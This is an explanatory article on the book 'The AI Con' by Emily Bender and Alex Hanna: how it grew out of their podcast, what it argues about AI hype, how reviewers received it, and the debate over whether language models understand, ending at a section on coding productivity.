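# "The AI Con": its origins in a podcast and how readers received it

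## How a group chat became a podcast and then a book

*The AI Con* is a book by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna about artificial intelligence and the claims people make for it. HarperCollins published it in the United States in May 2025, and the Bodley Head published it in Britain the same year. Bender and Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term, and that talk of its promise or its doom distracts from the harm automated systems already do. They call such talk "AI hype", meaning exaggerated claims, hopeful or fearful, that help sell technologies under the AI label. Many readers were sympathetic. Critics mainly objected that Bender and Hanna deny real capabilities and misdescribe the people who fear a catastrophe from AI.

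*The AI Con* grew out of a podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which grew out of private group chats where a handful of researchers made fun of things they had read. The jokes and the suspicion of other people's footnotes began well before anyone started writing the book.

### The authors and the parrot paper

Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where she directs the master's programme in computational linguistics. Hanna is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and lectures at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the biographies in 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna*. Neither trained as an AI researcher. Bender spent years on grammars that computers can process, and turned to the social effects of language technology around the end of 2016, as she told Hendrix (2023) in *Your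 Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, a Tech Policy Press interview. Hanna first studied social media and social movements, then the datasets behind machine learning and the people whose labour goes into them.

They write most about large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train an LLM on a vast amount of text. The program predicts the missing piece of a passage, and the training software adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the right prediction more likely next time. After enough rounds, the program can plausibly continue almost any text.

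Bender's view that a language model has nothing like understanding rests on a distinction between form and meaning. In her slides, Bender (2024) defines form as marks on a page, pixels or bytes, and meaning as a relationship between those forms and something outside language. The training text contains only the forms. Words that appear in similar contexts often have similar meanings, so a model of word patterns does contain clues about meaning. It also contains the biases of the people who wrote the text.

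That view underlies the paper that made Bender widely known. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They urged developers to weigh environmental and financial costs first, to curate and document their data rather than take in everything on the web, and to pursue research directions other than ever larger models. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a later post about the phrase, Bender quotes the paper's definition of the metaphor: a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Bender explained in Tech Brew's *Inside hotbutton research paper* (2021) that readers supply the meaning themselves, and so easily come to believe that the computer has told them something. She has since objected to people stretching the phrase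 to cover AI in general, when it was about language models used to produce text. She now also offers the name "synthetic text extruding machine" for models used this way.

Timnit Gebru, who shared first authorship with Bender, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors. Google's managers objected to the paper before it appeared. Gebru left the company in December 2020, and she and Google have disagreed ever since about whether she resigned or Google dismissed her. The first item of press coverage listed on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page is an MIT Technology Review article whose headline refers to "the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google". Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The paper's title page lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". In the slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender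 (2022) gives Mitchell's real name and credits three collaborators whom the title page omits. Gebru founded DAIR at the end of 2021. Hanna, who had been a senior research scientist on the same Google team, joined her there.

### From Twitter to Twitch

Bender and Hanna met on Twitter in 2020, in conversations about the social effects of AI products. Hanna was already working with Deb Raji, Amandalynne Paullada and Emily Denton, and because of those conversations the group invited Bender to its weekly video meetings. The meetings led to two papers relevant to the later book. *Data and its (dis)contents*, led by Paullada, surveys how machine learning researchers collect and use data. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, led by Raji, argues that the standard tests developers use to compare systems can't stand for general ability. It compares such a test to the museum in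 a 1973 *Sesame Street* book, from which it takes its title. The museum supposedly holds everything in the world, but Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

After the papers were done, the group kept using the chat, mostly to share bad articles and roll their eyes at them. Bender and Hanna have given three accounts of how the show began. In the preface to *The AI Con*, they say the idea came up in April 2022, in a chat with Gebru and Mitchell about how to respond to hype as long as a scientific paper or a podcast interview. Mitchell suggested something like *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy whose characters watch terrible science fiction films and talk over them.

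Bender told the story differently in the 2023 interview. She did not mention Mitchell, and said that the chat was among the paper's five authors and that she herself proposed the "Mystery Science Theater 3000 treatment" and asked who was in. She then admitted a "funny little secret", that she had never watched the show and only knew the concept. On the podcast's third birthday, Hanna and Bender (2025) again credited Mitchell, and added that the idea came up over a video of a talk that Bender did not know how to take apart in writing.

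The accounts are broadly consistent. Mitchell had the idea in the spring, and Bender took it up in the summer, very likely knowing the format from Mitchell's suggestion rather than from television. Only the membership of the chat remains unclear. In their second broadcast, *Can Machines Learn To Behave?*, Bender and Hanna (2022) mentioned that they had been discussing the idea for months, which supports the April date.

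That summer, Bender was provoked by "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", a Medium post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Medium put its reading time at about an hour. Bender usually answered such posts with a thread of tweets, but the thought of doing that for every paragraph exhausted her. The post, which became the first text the show took on, was partly a response to Bender herself. Agüera y Arcas discussed AI ethicists as a camp with too narrow a focus, cited the Stochastic Parrots paper, and in a footnote disputed its claims about energy use.

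Hanna, who had grown up watching the television show, worked out how to broadcast on Twitch, a live video site. During the first attempt, on 31 August 2022, she had to download new streaming software. They had allowed one hour for the whole post but got through only the introduction. They streamed a second hour on 6 September and a third on 23 September. At the start of the third, they worried that nobody was watching, until the counter showed seven people (Bender and Hanna, 2022).

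ChatGPT came out two months later. Bender told Hendrix that its release suddenly brought the general public into an argument she had been having mostly with other researchers. Viewers had been asking for an audio version, and Hanna brought in a friend, the radio producer Christie Taylor. The recording of the first stream, *Can Machines Learn To Behave?* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), came out as a podcast episode on 31 May 2023, nine months after the stream.

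### How an episode works

The basic format is to read one long text aloud and respond to it. In the second episode Bender and Hanna take turns reading from the post and stop to respond wherever something bothers them, while viewers comment in a live chat. They also replace some of the terms they read. In the first episode Hanna, irritated by the phrase "an AI" because it suggests a creature, had started to say "mathy math" instead, and both hosts did so from then on. They changed "speech recognition" to "automatic transcription" and "image recognition" to "image labelling" because the usual terms imply that the software has cognition. They don't rebut everything, and when Agüera y Arcas wrote that no ideal bicycle exists against which to measure real ones, Hanna said that they agreed.

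This was slow, and by the third episode they had changed their method. Each read the rest of the post beforehand and picked out passages, and they used the search function to jump from one passage to the next. Bender told the audience that they were no longer being thorough.

One of her picks shows what a linguist can contribute. Agüera y Arcas had described the training task, in which the program guesses a missing word, as several tests in one. If the missing word is "volcano", the guess tests reading comprehension; if it is "cone", for the shape of a volcano, it tests general knowledge; and if it is "Mount Melbourne", it tests specialist geography. Bender applied the parrot argument and replied that all of these test the same thing, how word forms are distributed. Answers like this led some people to call her and Gebru "capability deniers", a label she mentioned to Hendrix with some amusement.

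Agüera y Arcas used the term "veridical bias" for cases where a system reproduces a real imbalance, such as the larger number of male doctors, and attached footnote 38. Bender looked up the cited paper, by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, and reported that the term is not there. She concluded that he "made it up" and then "slapped a footnote on it". She was right about the term, but in the sentence she read out from the paper, the researchers refer to "our historic biases" and allow that these may be "even simply veridical", which is close to what Agüera y Arcas meant. He had turned their adjective into jargon, which is a lesser fault than inventing the term.

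Other checks were even quicker. In the second episode, a footnote led to a paper on human-like effects in the reasoning of language models. Hanna read out the title, Bender said that language models don't reason, and they moved on. Reading live favors quick responses, so listeners have to look elsewhere to find out whether the cited experiment was any good.

The hosts had their own reasons to care about citations. In the third episode, Bender recalled that Google staff had faulted the Stochastic Parrots draft for missing references when it already had 128, and did not tell the authors which ones were missing. Hanna pointed out that a post by a Google vice president must have gone through the same approval process, and said its references were mostly preprints and company blog posts.

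At least one complaint of this kind led to a change. In 2023 a group of researchers published a paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's model GPT-4, and they took their definition of intelligence from an editorial signed by 52 psychologists. Hanna considered the editorial racist. The lead author got in touch, and the reference was removed. Hanna still objected to the research programme behind it, and Bender declined to credit the podcast with the change because she had also been complaining on Twitter.

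Since the fourth or fifth episode, the show has closed with "Fresh AI Hell", a few minutes of short items that need no analysis. Bender gives Hanna a prompt, and Hanna improvises a song or a sketch, often as a demon, before the two go through the links. Hanna and Bender's compilation of these segments includes a sea shanty that ends with "ridicule as praxis", their term for mockery as a deliberate method of criticism.

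### What the book kept

Bender and Hanna wrote the book in late 2024, at what felt to them like the height of a bubble, and said they wanted to inhibit the next one. They did not meet in person until March 2025.

The preface repeats the podcast's opening lines almost word for word, including the advice to always read the footnotes. The British edition has about sixty pages of notes for fewer than two hundred pages of text, and the journalist Decca Muldowney checked the facts. The authors also kept the podcast's renaming of AI, asking readers to imagine scare quotes around every "AI" or substitute "mathy maths" or "a racist pile of linear algebra". They kept its humour too, which the preface presents as a way of sharpening the analysis and which later divided reviewers.

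*The AI Con* drops the podcast's line-by-line reading. Its first chapter still opens like an episode, with a single piece of hype: a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity. After that, the chapters are arranged by subject, from work and social services to art, journalism and science. The show had already covered much of this. One drawback of the new arrangement is that it leaves little room for long quotations. Listeners to the early episodes heard long stretches of Agüera y Arcas in his own words, including agreeable passages.

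DAIR played a supporting role in the podcast and book. It employs Hanna, and its *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* page presents the show as an institute project, with pointers to the Twitch channel, recordings and newsletter. Early on, DAIR also paid for live captions. Its staff have been regular guests, with DAIR listing episodes featuring Gebru and Adrienne Williams. Muldowney, now the institute's writer-in-residence, writes the newsletter with the two hosts, and Gebru supplied a quotation for the book's cover. But Bender works for the University of Washington, she and Hanna hold the book's copyright, and commercial publishers released it.

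In September 2025 Hanna put the podcast's total downloads at 250,000, about half of them from that year, and thought the book had helped. Bender and Hanna have kept up the pace of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* since, releasing eleven episodes between 24 June and 24 November 2026, roughly one a fortnight, with Ozzy Llinas Goodman as producer. *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), the latest episode and the 89th, runs for just under 55 minutes and covers the American elections, a bill on permits for data centres, and the Democrats' dealings with AI safety groups.

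## What the book argues and how the press reviewed it

*The AI Con* mainly argues that "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. Bender and Hanna say companies use the word when they profit from people believing that a product resembles a human being and can do things that need human judgment, perception or creativity. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as AI because nobody claims they are like people. The history of the label fits this argument fairly well. While funding for AI research was scarce, companies that sold machine translation, speech synthesis or robots did not call them AI. That changed in the 2010s, when cheaper chips and plentiful data from the web first made deep learning, a way of finding patterns in huge datasets, practical.

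The science writer James Gleick points out in his New York Review of Books essay, *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters* (2025), that "artificial intelligence" named a research project long before companies used it to sell software. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and three colleagues defined the term in 1955, when they proposed to study whether machines could use language, handle abstract ideas and create. Bender and Hanna give a less flattering account, in which one of the four, John McCarthy, needed a name for a workshop on several loosely related subjects and wanted one that would keep out Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Even if the name began that way, it can still refer to something, and Bender (2026) has since written that it names a research field, among other things. She still declines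 to define it, because definitions depend on the idea of human intelligence, which she also considers ill-defined.

Bender and Hanna suggest speaking of "automation" instead, and asking what exactly a system automates. They sort the products sold as AI into five kinds. Some make consequential decisions, such as who gets bail, a loan or a job interview. Some classify things, such as pictures of Grandma on a phone, or a face from a security camera that is matched to a driver's licence. Recommender systems pick a user's next film or post based on what that user and similar users chose before. Others convert information from one form to another, such as speech into text or one language into another. (In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and the Israeli authorities arrested him without asking anyone who spoke Arabic.) The fifth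 kind, which includes ChatGPT, generates text and images.

When all five are called "AI", people who admire one are more willing to trust the others. Someone who has enjoyed talking to a chatbot may more easily believe that "AI" can also predict which prisoners will reoffend.

The lawyer Jerry Lawson, in LLRX's *Book Review* (2025), accuses Bender and Hanna of lumping different technologies together themselves, by treating old problems with credit scoring and facial recognition as if they counted against chatbots. Their first chapter sets out to separate the kinds of technology, so they haven't confused them. But the harms it lists come from many different kinds, and they don't ask how far a failure of one kind is evidence about another. One of their cases is the formula that graded British students in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their exams, and it isn't clear that anyone ever sold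 that formula as AI.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

The opening chapter's first example of real harm is the arrest of Robert Williams. Detroit police searched 49 million photos for a match to a still from a surveillance video of a theft, and the software picked out Williams's driver's licence. In January 2020, two years after the theft, they arrested him in front of his two young daughters. According to Bender and Hanna, the detectives did not acknowledge the mistake until Williams held the printed still next to his face.

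In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*, Bender listed the questions she would ask about any such product, and they work well on this one. The first are what goes in, what comes out, and whether the input holds enough information to produce the output. A recording of speech holds enough for a transcript, but a photo of a face can't show that someone is a criminal, because "criminal" is a social category and not a physical trait. Face matching falls somewhere between the two. A good photo can narrow down who a person is, but the software only reports who looks similar, and the police wanted to know who stole something. The size of the search makes this worse, because a program that wrongly matched one photo in a million would still turn up about 49 wrong people among 49 million.

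Bender would then ask how the developers tested the system and whether the test resembled actual use. Most of the known false matches involve Black people, and Williams is Black. Porcha Woodruff, who is also Black, was eight months pregnant when police detained her for eleven hours in 2023 over a car theft, although the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Finally, Bender would ask who benefits, who suffers and what recourse they have. Williams sued Detroit with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and in June 2024 he won a settlement that included money and new limits on how the city's police use facial recognition.

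Bender and Hanna see a common pattern in such stories, in which someone oversells a system, people rely on it as advertised, and somebody gets hurt. In Williams's case, they document the last two steps but don't report what the vendor had promised. The detectives could have compared two faces whatever they believed about AI. The case is strong evidence that people trust automated results too much, but it has no bearing on what language models can do.

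### Imagined minds and hidden workers

The book treats text generators as a special case because people come to know each other's minds through language, and readers reflexively imagine a mind behind fluent text. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of the book, Bender and Hanna call the result a parlour trick.

Bender and Hanna cite as a precedent ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist is one of the few people who can keep up a conversation without knowing anything about the world. He was shocked by how quickly people treated the program as a person, and he spent the rest of his life as a critic of AI. ELIZA shows that a user's feeling of being understood is poor evidence that the program understands.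 It can't show what a much larger program does or fails to do, and for that Bender and Hanna need Bender's older argument about form and meaning. Gleick adds that programmers now deliberately strengthen the impression of a person by having chatbots call themselves "I".

Imagining that AI has a mind also hides the people whose work it relies on. In the Next Big Idea Club's *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain*, Bender and Hanna describe workers, many of them in poorer countries, who moderate content, test chatbots for toxic output and even steer "fully automated" vehicles remotely. The poet and linguist Judith Bishop supports some of this account from experience. In her Australian Book Review essay, *AI will kill us/save us*, she discloses that she worked for seventeen years at Appen, a company that supplies data work to technology firms. She did not work in the division with the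 worst reputation, but what she saw from a distance matched reports that the industry treats its crowd workers as disposable.

Developers train image generators on artists' work without asking the artists, some of whom now use tools called Glaze and Nightshade to make their pictures useless for training.

On jobs, the slogan is that AI will not take your job but will make it "shittier". Hanna told Hendrix that people end up babysitting chatbots or working around them, or that employers lay them off and hire them back as gig workers. She cited a Danish survey of about 25,000 workers that, as she recalled, found either no real productivity gains or gains outweighed by new tasks the tools had created. That finding supports her point about babysitting, but productivity figures don't show whether the jobs got worse.

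### Remedies

The last chapter gives practical advice, which Mulvihill (2026) summarises in *CBR* with page references. It begins with questions like Bender's and a rule of thumb that a system is probably pure hype if nobody will tell you how it works. It also advises readers to choose their words carefully. Bender and Hanna reject "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements because the word makes a predictable failure of a company's product sound like a mental experience.

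Bender and Hanna want governments to enforce existing laws without exempting AI, ban certain uses outright, and make companies prove that their products are not harmful. The third rule would change the most, since people like Williams now usually have to prove that they were harmed. Bender and Hanna also want to restore some friction to how people look for information, because they think seamless answers mainly benefit the companies that provide them.

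Bender and Hanna don't object to building technology. Bishop points to their example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori-led organisation that makes speech recognition for the Māori language, with the community's consent and under a licence that protects its data. They advise everyone else to refuse AI, in the tradition of the Luddites, and to mock it. For example, they tell readers to "troll the hell out of" friends who post AI-generated art on Instagram.

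### What reviewers accepted and doubted

Reviews in the American trade magazines, which cover books for shops and libraries, were mostly favorable. Kirkus concluded that the bots probably won't kill you or save you. Library Journal praised the explanation of generative AI and gave the book a starred review. Publishers Weekly called it a "scathing takedown" but found that it risked becoming an undigested series of anecdotes.

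Steven Poole reviewed *The AI Con* for the Guardian on 19 May 2025. He enjoyed its sarcasm and found its case persuasive that relying on AI is bad for everyone. In the lines quoted on the book's website, he refers to "what they think is just another tech bubble", attributing that view to the book without endorsing it.

Gleick agreed more fully. He opened with a 1950 experiment in which Shannon had his wife Betty guess a passage from a detective story one letter at a time. She got 69 per cent right because she knew the patterns of English. Gleick presented ChatGPT as the same method with far more text and computing power, and he accepted that such models neither think nor understand. But he took the opposing view more seriously than Bender and Hanna do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had answered the Stochastic Parrots paper by tweeting that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Gleick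 thought this less childish than it sounds, since observing that people are machines is another way to resolve the question. He reviewed the book together with James Boyle's *The Line*, about whether machines might one day count as persons, and called Boyle's argument cogent.

Two other reviewers paired *The AI Con* with *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's investigation of OpenAI, which drew on more than 150 interviews with insiders. Hao had also supplied a quotation for the cover of Bender and Hanna's book. Tyler Austin Harper discussed both books in the Atlantic on 6 June 2025, in *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*. In the passages reprinted in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*, Harper calls the foundation of the industry a scam and borrows Bender and Hanna's point about imagining a mind behind the text. He is encouraged by a Pew survey in which 56 per cent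 of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to make the country better. Briefly's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent* picked out his caveat that a con can still involve a remarkable and useful technology that may transform the world. Bender and Hanna accept that spell-checkers and software that flags parts of an X-ray are useful, but they see much less use in chatbots.

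Bishop contrasted Hao's method, exposure, with Bender and Hanna's, ridicule. She had met some of the arguments in "The AI Con" before but thought the book gathered them usefully and entertainingly. She also slightly misapplied one. Bender and Hanna wrote that stories of murderous machines make developers look "powerful—if not godlike", but Bishop applied the words to optimistic visions.

Reviews in the scientific press were also favorable, judging by the extracts on the book's website. Nature's reviewer answered the last chapter's title, "Do You Believe in Hope After Hype?", with "a resounding yes". Science's reviewer traced the argument from Cold War militarism to today's promoters. New Scientist's reviewer found many of the points about harm to society correct "regardless of whether you think these systems might be more powerful" than Bender and Hanna suggest, which sets aside the half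 of the thesis about how powerful the systems are.

The podcast tells listeners to check the footnotes, and the quotations on the website are worth checking too. The one credited to the New York Review begins with a sentence about plagiarism, mimicry and exploited labour that does not appear in the text on Gleick's own site and may be the magazine's summary of his piece. The rest of the quotation is Gleick's. The extract from Publishers Weekly leaves out the remark about anecdotes. In the extract from The Conversation, the reviewer agrees that AI is a con, but the extract stops just before he explains why that may not matter.

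### Whether debunking works

*Is AI a con?* (Munn, 2025) is a review by Luke Munn, a University of Queensland researcher who has published his own criticism of AI models. It appeared first in The Conversation and then in Scroll.in. Munn praises Bender and Hanna for opening the "black box" to lay readers and thinks they are strongest on the companies and interests around the technology. But he calls attacking the "intelligence" of AI "a losing move". He argues that a simulation of thinking is enough in many jobs, because users make allowances for it and managers have staked money and reputations on it. He quotes an order from Duolingo's chief engineering officer that staff should start every task with AI, however small.

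Bender and Hanna do discuss managers. They define hype largely through the fear of missing out, and one of their examples is the manager who buys in because competitors will otherwise "eat your lunch". But this somewhat supports Munn's argument. If managers buy out of fear, proof that the product doesn't think will not stop them. Bender and Hanna respond better with their other questions, about who benefits and who gets hurt, which Munn also recommends.

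He is less hopeful about refusal, because gig workers often can't refuse the way a well-paid consultant can. Bender and Hanna allow for this by addressing the call to people in a position to resist.

Marc Schroeder, who teaches computer science at Mount Royal University, made a similar point from the side of organised labour. In *The AI Con by Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna*, written for CAUT, the Canadian university teachers' association of which he is vice-president, he finds the debunking convincing and the politics thin. He writes that governments are "all-in" on AI, so a list of good regulations needs a force behind it, and that the book says little about unions apart from the Hollywood strikes of 2023. His complaint is fair to the book as he describes it, but less fair to Bender and Hanna, who largely agree with him. When they spoke to Hendrix, Hanna went through union contracts that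 restrict generative AI, from screenwriters to public service workers in Pennsylvania, and Bender described laws protecting the right to organise as a kind of AI regulation.

### Snark and sources

Reviewers disagreed most about the jokes, which admirers thought strengthened the book. The Los Angeles Review of Books reviewer wrote that much of the book's force depends on its comic tone, and John L. Walters of Eye, a design magazine, recommended its "rollicking" style to readers with no academic background. Campbell Wilson liked the book even though he runs a laboratory that develops AI for law enforcement. In *What are we talking about when we talk about AI?*, Wilson (2025) joked that his lab should have put "Automated Statistical Data Analysis" in its name instead of AI. His favourite of the book's remedies was "ridicule as praxis".

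Lawson thought the style often put snark before substance. He enjoyed the snark when it targeted an industry figure who warns that AI could destroy humanity and then opposes any limits on it. But he thought "mathy maths" sounded like an insult from a frustrated schoolchild, and that using "synthetic text extruding machine" instead of the ordinary term made the book less credible. He also found the pages on the racist history of intelligence testing irrelevant. They are relevant to the argument about the word "intelligence", though not to someone choosing software. He concluded that the book was a polemic disguised as analysis.

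Pirli (2026), in *CBR*, took the title alone as a declaration of polemic, and when Hendrix politely called the podcast mirthful, Bender corrected him: "It's snarky." The snark can get in the way of the argument, and a reader on Goodreads gave a better example of this than any of Lawson's. This reader had wanted to like the book but could not work out whether Bender and Hanna believe that AI will replace jobs, because a joke about bosses saving money by replacing you sat beside a sentence that pointed the other way. Bender and Hanna hold, consistently enough, that employers can replace people with software that does the work badly, but Hanna explains this more clearly in the interview, where she isn't trying to be funny.

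Lawson's most serious charge is that Bender and Hanna fall short of their own promise to give credit where it is due. On page 97 they dispute a claim that AI could be the "biggest equity opportunity" education has ever had, but attribute it only to a professor at the Wharton business school. Lawson identifies him as Ethan Mollick, who writes a widely read blog on using AI and published a bestseller on the subject in April 2024, months before Bender and Hanna finished writing.

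Lawson quotes that promise from the preface but leaves out the next sentence, which tells readers that the sources are in the endnotes, and he never mentions the endnotes. Bender told Hendrix that their editor would not allow note numbers in the text, so nothing on page 97 would point a reader to an endnote. A note crediting Mollick would answer the charge of hiding a source, though it would still be odd to argue with a well-known opponent without naming him in the text.

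Lawson also objects to their rebuttal of Mollick, which appeals to what "we know from a long history of ed tech". He is right that this is an assertion, at least in the passage he quotes. He replies that AI would have helped him when he taught a crowded class in one of the poorest counties in West Virginia, years before any such tool existed.

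## The objection that the book denies what AI can do

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, agrees with Bender and Hanna about the AI industry. In The India Forum's *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (2025), he writes that greedy corporations dominate the field, and that software sold to predict people's behaviour deserves the name "AI con". He extends the book's complaint about unpaid labour to the volunteers who wrote Wikipedia, posted their code publicly or answered questions on message boards. But he thinks an industry can behave badly and still produce major scientific progress, and that Bender and Hanna acknowledge only the bad behaviour.

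His first example is the book's discussion of science, in which Bender and Hanna describe researchers who misuse AI but never mention the protein-folding work behind part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Researchers had struggled for decades to predict the shape from the amino acid sequence until a team at Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, a neural network that drew on methods from language processing.

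Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, effectively replies to this objection. She lists protein-shape software among the technologies that people lump together as AI, and argues that these are separate, purpose-built systems even when they share components. On that view, AlphaFold's success is not evidence of what chatbots can do. This argument is fair and matches the book's first chapter, but it doesn't excuse the omission. One clear example of success would have helped readers who had just learned to judge each system separately. The Nobel committee announced the prize in October 2024, around the time Bender and Hanna were writing.

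### A sum and a board game

Raju's main argument is about language models. Bender holds that a program trained only on text can't learn what the text means, and Raju answers with a sum. Modern models use a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The number of possible sequences of six tokens is therefore at least

$$100{,}000^6 = (10^5)^6 = 10^{30}.$$

People have written far fewer sentences than that. If a hundred billion people had each written a million, the total would be 10^17, which is ten trillion times too few. A model can't have memorised every input it might receive, so Raju concludes that it must have developed "some efficient internal representation of language and the world".

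Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, which weakens the calculation. If only a hundred tokens could sensibly come next at each step, there are 100^6, or 10^12, sensible sequences of six. Developers now train models on more than 10^13 tokens, so a model could in principle have seen most of those sequences. But the argument holds for longer inputs, because even with only ten sensible choices at each step, there are 10^30 possible sequences of thirty tokens (about two lines of text). So rote copying can't explain how models answer questions that nobody has asked before.

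But Bender never claimed that it could. Her 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot describes a system that stitches sequences together by probability, and such a system produces new sentences all the time. Even a much simpler program can do this with a table of which words tend to follow which. It is harder to explain why a chatbot's new sentences so often fit the question, and Raju's sum can't show whether that takes a model of the world or only very good statistics about words.

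For that he relies on an experiment with Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small relative of ChatGPT's underlying model on lists of moves. They gave it only the squares played, in order, with no information about a board, colours or flipping. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, it chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, this copy chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

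The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. The best probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong. Since a probe can find information that the model never uses, the researchers also changed the internal numbers to flip a disc on the implied board. The model's next moves then mostly suited the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

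Later work both strengthened and limited the finding. The first team's simplest probes had failed on more than 20 per cent of squares. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found that simple probes worked very well when they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by those directions contained streets that could not exist, and closing 1 per cent of the real streets cut the best accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. In their Othello tests, a model trained on random games represented the board coherently, but one trained on championship games did not.

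The Othello result counts against Bender. She defines meaning as a relationship between words and something outside language, and a program trained only on notation kept track of something outside the notation, the board, and used it to choose moves. But Othello is an unusually easy case because a list of moves determines the whole position, whereas no amount of writing about cats could capture everything about a cat. Raju himself accepts that language models have a poor grasp of how physical things behave.

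### What the thing is

Bender debated the question in public on 25 March 2025, two months before the book came out, with Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had been lead author on the "sparks" paper about GPT-4 while at Microsoft. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender called understanding an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. She argued that nobody can assess such evidence while companies hide their training data, because a good answer may only reflect how closely the system models that data.

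Bubeck agreed that benchmarks can't show understanding. He thought people could judge it only by questioning a system at length, and suggested they ask instead whether the chatbot had helped them understand something. He also said that language models might make breakthroughs in mathematics, but that people would not accept a breakthrough until they fully understood it.

Brad DeLong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, is much closer to Bender and Hanna's views. He loves their podcast, avoids the term "AI" and calls the boom "ludicrous and delusional". On 2 October 2025 he went to a discussion of the book at Berkeley, with Hanna and Gebru on the panel, and came away "very frustrated". In *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, DeLong (2025) complains that the speakers agreed on what AI is not but hardly mentioned what it is.

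DeLong borrows a contrast from his friend Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University. One can say that a chatbot is just a Markov model, a program that picks each word by probability from the words before it, or one can be amazed that a Markov model can do what a chatbot does. DeLong is amazed, and he wants to know what people like Mark Zuckerberg have seen that makes them commit so much money.

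DeLong had not yet read the whole book. In it, Bender and Hanna answer part of his question by sorting AI into five kinds and explaining how text generators work. Their comparison with ELIZA doesn't help answer the rest, because ELIZA couldn't write a working program or pass an exam.

### Process and outcome

Lawson, the lawyer who found the book too snarky, argues in his LLRX review that Bender and Hanna so dislike how chatbots produce text that they won't admit the text can be useful. He takes this distinction between process and outcome from Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the law.

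Lawson's example comes from an interview with the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz. After letting Bender and Hanna make their case for 26 minutes, Kantrowitz told them that ChatGPT had helped him get more out of a short holiday in Paris. They advised him to worry less about efficiency, look at French newspapers and ask people in the street. Kantrowitz doesn't speak French, and Lawson thought the advice condescending. Lawson is right about Paris, because a tourist can judge a suggestion by following it, and it matters little how the program came up with it.

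Bender's reasons for refusing chatbots are stronger where people can't check the answer. In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) explains that older chatbots handled a fixed range of requests. Extending that range was slow, but users could tell fairly well what the chatbots could do. A language model will reply to anything, so users can't judge its abilities by what it responds to. At the debate, she said that synthetic text is worse than nothing in schools, healthcare and the legal system, which are already under strain. A patient who can't tell a correct diagnosis from a plausible one has good reason to care how it was produced. But Bender and Hanna gave Kantrowitz much the same advice about his holiday, where these reasons are weaker.

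Bender and Hanna had already faced the charge of "capability denial" in 2023, when they spoke to Hendrix. Bender guessed that it referred to the abilities that supposedly emerge in large models, and replied that people who see them are fooling themselves with plausible text. Hanna thought the term sounded a bit ableist. She also described a quarrel on Twitter, where people wanted critics to begin by admitting that the technology was impressive. "Sure, okay, they're doing some interesting things," she said, but she saw no need for critics to celebrate the technology when plenty of others already did.

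In her answer, Hanna mostly chooses not to spend time on AI's capabilities, rather than denying them. That's reasonable on a comedy podcast, but it leaves a gap in a book that urges people to refuse a technology, because they need to know what they would be giving up.

### Twice as fast, or twenty times

Programming is the most common counterexample. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna devoted a podcast episode, *Beware the 20x Engineer*, to the argument that language models may be bad at some things but are undeniably useful for writing code. They promised to break down the "key myths" about productivity in the technology industry.

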